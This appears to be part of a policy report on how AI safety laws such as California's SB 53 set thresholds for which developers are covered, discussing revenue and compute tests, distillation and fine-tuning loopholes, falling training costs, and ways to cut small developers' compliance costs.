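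California's expert advisers, Bommasani and colleagues, took a different view three weeks earlier and recommended choosing a threshold that matches the rule's purpose. Legislators can use revenue or the number of employees if they want to protect start-ups. They should look at what models can do in tests if they want to prevent misuse, and count a model's users if they worry about society's dependence on it.

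By that standard, revenue is a poor way to decide who must guard against catastrophes. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because they can miss small but important developers and catch huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. California's law avoids catching those huge companies, because a supermarket chain with $10 billion in revenue is exempt unless it trains a frontier model. But the law can still miss small, important developers. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose published figures imply that it trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

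If the threshold is based on dangerous abilities, a developer won't know whether the law applies until it has trained and tested the model, which is too late to follow any rules about training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brought new duties.

A legislature could reduce that problem by screening developers in two steps. Bommasani and colleagues say that if lawmakers use training compute at all, it may work best as a cheap first filter. The law could require every developer above a fairly low level of compute to take a short standard test, and impose the full duties only on those whose models did badly. Suppose 20 small developers each take a $100,000 test and one model turns out to be dangerous. The tests would cost $2 million and the full duties would cost that one developer another $2 million, for a total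 of $4 million. Imposing the full duties on all 20 would cost $40 million. The saving is worth having only if the short test rarely misses a dangerous model.

### Staying under the line

A developer might try to avoid a threshold by splitting into several companies. SB 53 makes this difficult by counting the combined revenue of all companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law use similar tests, and that with so few frontier developers, cheating would be easy to spot.

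*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, because two independent companies could share the work of training a model without either controlling the other.

Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains a large "teacher" model with 9 × 10^25 operations, uses another 10^25 to generate training data with it, then trains a smaller "student" on those data with 3 × 10^25. The whole project takes 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but neither training run reaches 10^26. AGORA's text of SB 53 counts a model's original training and later modifications but doesn't mention a separate teacher, so on a narrow reading the developer has no frontier model.

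Reported costs can be misleadingly low when they leave out work on related models. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost less than $6 million to develop, but Casper and colleagues note that this figure left out the cost of R1, the model whose outputs helped train V3. They recommend counting all the technical work in a project, including failed attempts, and requiring an itemised account that an auditor can check.

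They make an exception for work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing whether a model could help with a weapon. Without this exception, a developer just below the threshold could stay there by skipping safety tests. They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute. With only one, a developer could avoid it by switching between data written by people, which is expensive but takes no computing power, and data generated by a model, which is cheap but takes a lot.

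The more a developer would save by staying under a threshold, the harder it will try to do so. For a company with $500 million in revenue, compliance costs of $2 million are 0.4% of revenue, and few companies would turn away customers or redesign a model to save that much. A rule that required a 90-day wait or expensive security would give them a much stronger reason to stay under the threshold.

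The opposite problem is that a company may decide the law doesn't apply to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI that let companies judge for themselves whether they were covered, and hardly any visibly complied. Outsiders can check a public company's revenue fairly easily in its accounts, but training compute is harder to check unless the data centre's owner reports it.

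### When frontier abilities become cheap

The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler estimated that training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024. A company with a $20 million budget couldn't have afforded that, so the 10^26 threshold exempted small companies even without a revenue threshold. But computing gets cheaper, and if its price halves every two years, the same training run will cost $17.5 million by mid-2028. A law that uses only that threshold will then start to cover small companies. SB 1047 included a $100 million cost test to prevent this.

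Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with less computing. In 2024, researchers at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first took 10^26 operations would take an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10^25. Even if computing were no cheaper, the training run would cost about $9 million. Three months after that, training a model with the same ability would take less compute than the EU's threshold as well.

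The estimate ranges from five to 14 months, and it is based on how well models predict text, which may be a poor guide to how quickly the computation needed for dangerous abilities falls. But even at the slow end of that range, the ability would take only 3 × 10^25 operations after two years, well below the American threshold.

A small company may not need to train a powerful model if it can download one. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models with published weights were about three months behind the best models overall. The AI Futures Project's more recent estimate that America leads China by four to eight months is also a rough guide to this lag, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models. Both estimates concern general ability, so the lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous ability.

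SB 53 leaves a gap for companies that modify existing models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of compute to train a frontier model. A start-up that downloads such a model and spends $10,000 removing its safeguards has used almost no compute, so it would apparently have no duties to the state under the law, not even to report incidents. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for companies that modified a covered model, but $10,000 of work would have been too little to reach it.

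California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. If it recommended a change in January and the legislature passed one that autumn, the new definition would normally apply from the following January. By then, a company could have downloaded an open model as capable as the best one available when the department reported.

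Regulators elsewhere can act faster. New York's regulator can write rules under the RAISE Act, as Gluck notes, although the statute sets the thresholds. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities or reach, even if training it took fewer than 10^25 operations, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models it has missed. A legislature that wants to exempt small developers could give its regulator a similar power.

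### Lowering the cost and keeping the duty

Governments can also make compliance cheaper for small developers. The cheapest way is to require less paperwork. OSHA, for example, excuses most employers with ten or fewer workers from keeping routine injury records, but they still have to protect those workers from toxic chemicals. An AI law could excuse a small developer from publishing a long framework while still requiring it to test a dangerous model and secure its weights.

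Simpler reporting also lowers costs. Besides letting a system card serve as the transparency report, SB 53 allows the state to accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a reporting system in which developers don't have to submit the same information twice. But reporting accounts for only part of the $2 million, and simplifying it won't make a difficult evaluation much cheaper.

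Developers could share the cost of evaluations. If ten developers split the $2 million cost of building a cybersecurity test, each pays $200,000, or 1% of the small developer's budget instead of 10%. They would have to keep the questions secret, since a model trained on them would score well without being safe. They would also need to replace the test as models improved, and a small company might need help running it.

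A public institute could test small developers' models for free. The American and British governments already have institutes that test frontier models, mostly by agreement with large developers, and a legislature could fund them to test small developers' models too. The public would also get a result that the developer hadn't produced. The institute would need enough staff to test promptly, because delays would cost small developers the money they had saved on fees.

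California has started to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It would support safety testing as well as AI research, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that the state expected the planning alone to cost about $2.5 million, and that the cost of running the cluster was unknown but potentially significant. Free computing would help a small developer run evaluations, but the developer could also use it to train a more dangerous model. The state could set aside part of the cluster for safety testing.

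Cash subsidies are more flexible. If the government paid 90% of the $2 million annual cost for each of five small developers, it would spend $9 million a year, and each developer would pay $200,000. But taxpayers would then be covering a cost of making a private product safe, which could encourage companies to build risky models they would otherwise have avoided. A loan that the developer repays once its revenue passes $500 million would leave more of the cost with the company. New York already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its scheme. A legislature could fund subsidies or loans with a similar fee, although large developers would then be subsidising their future competitors.
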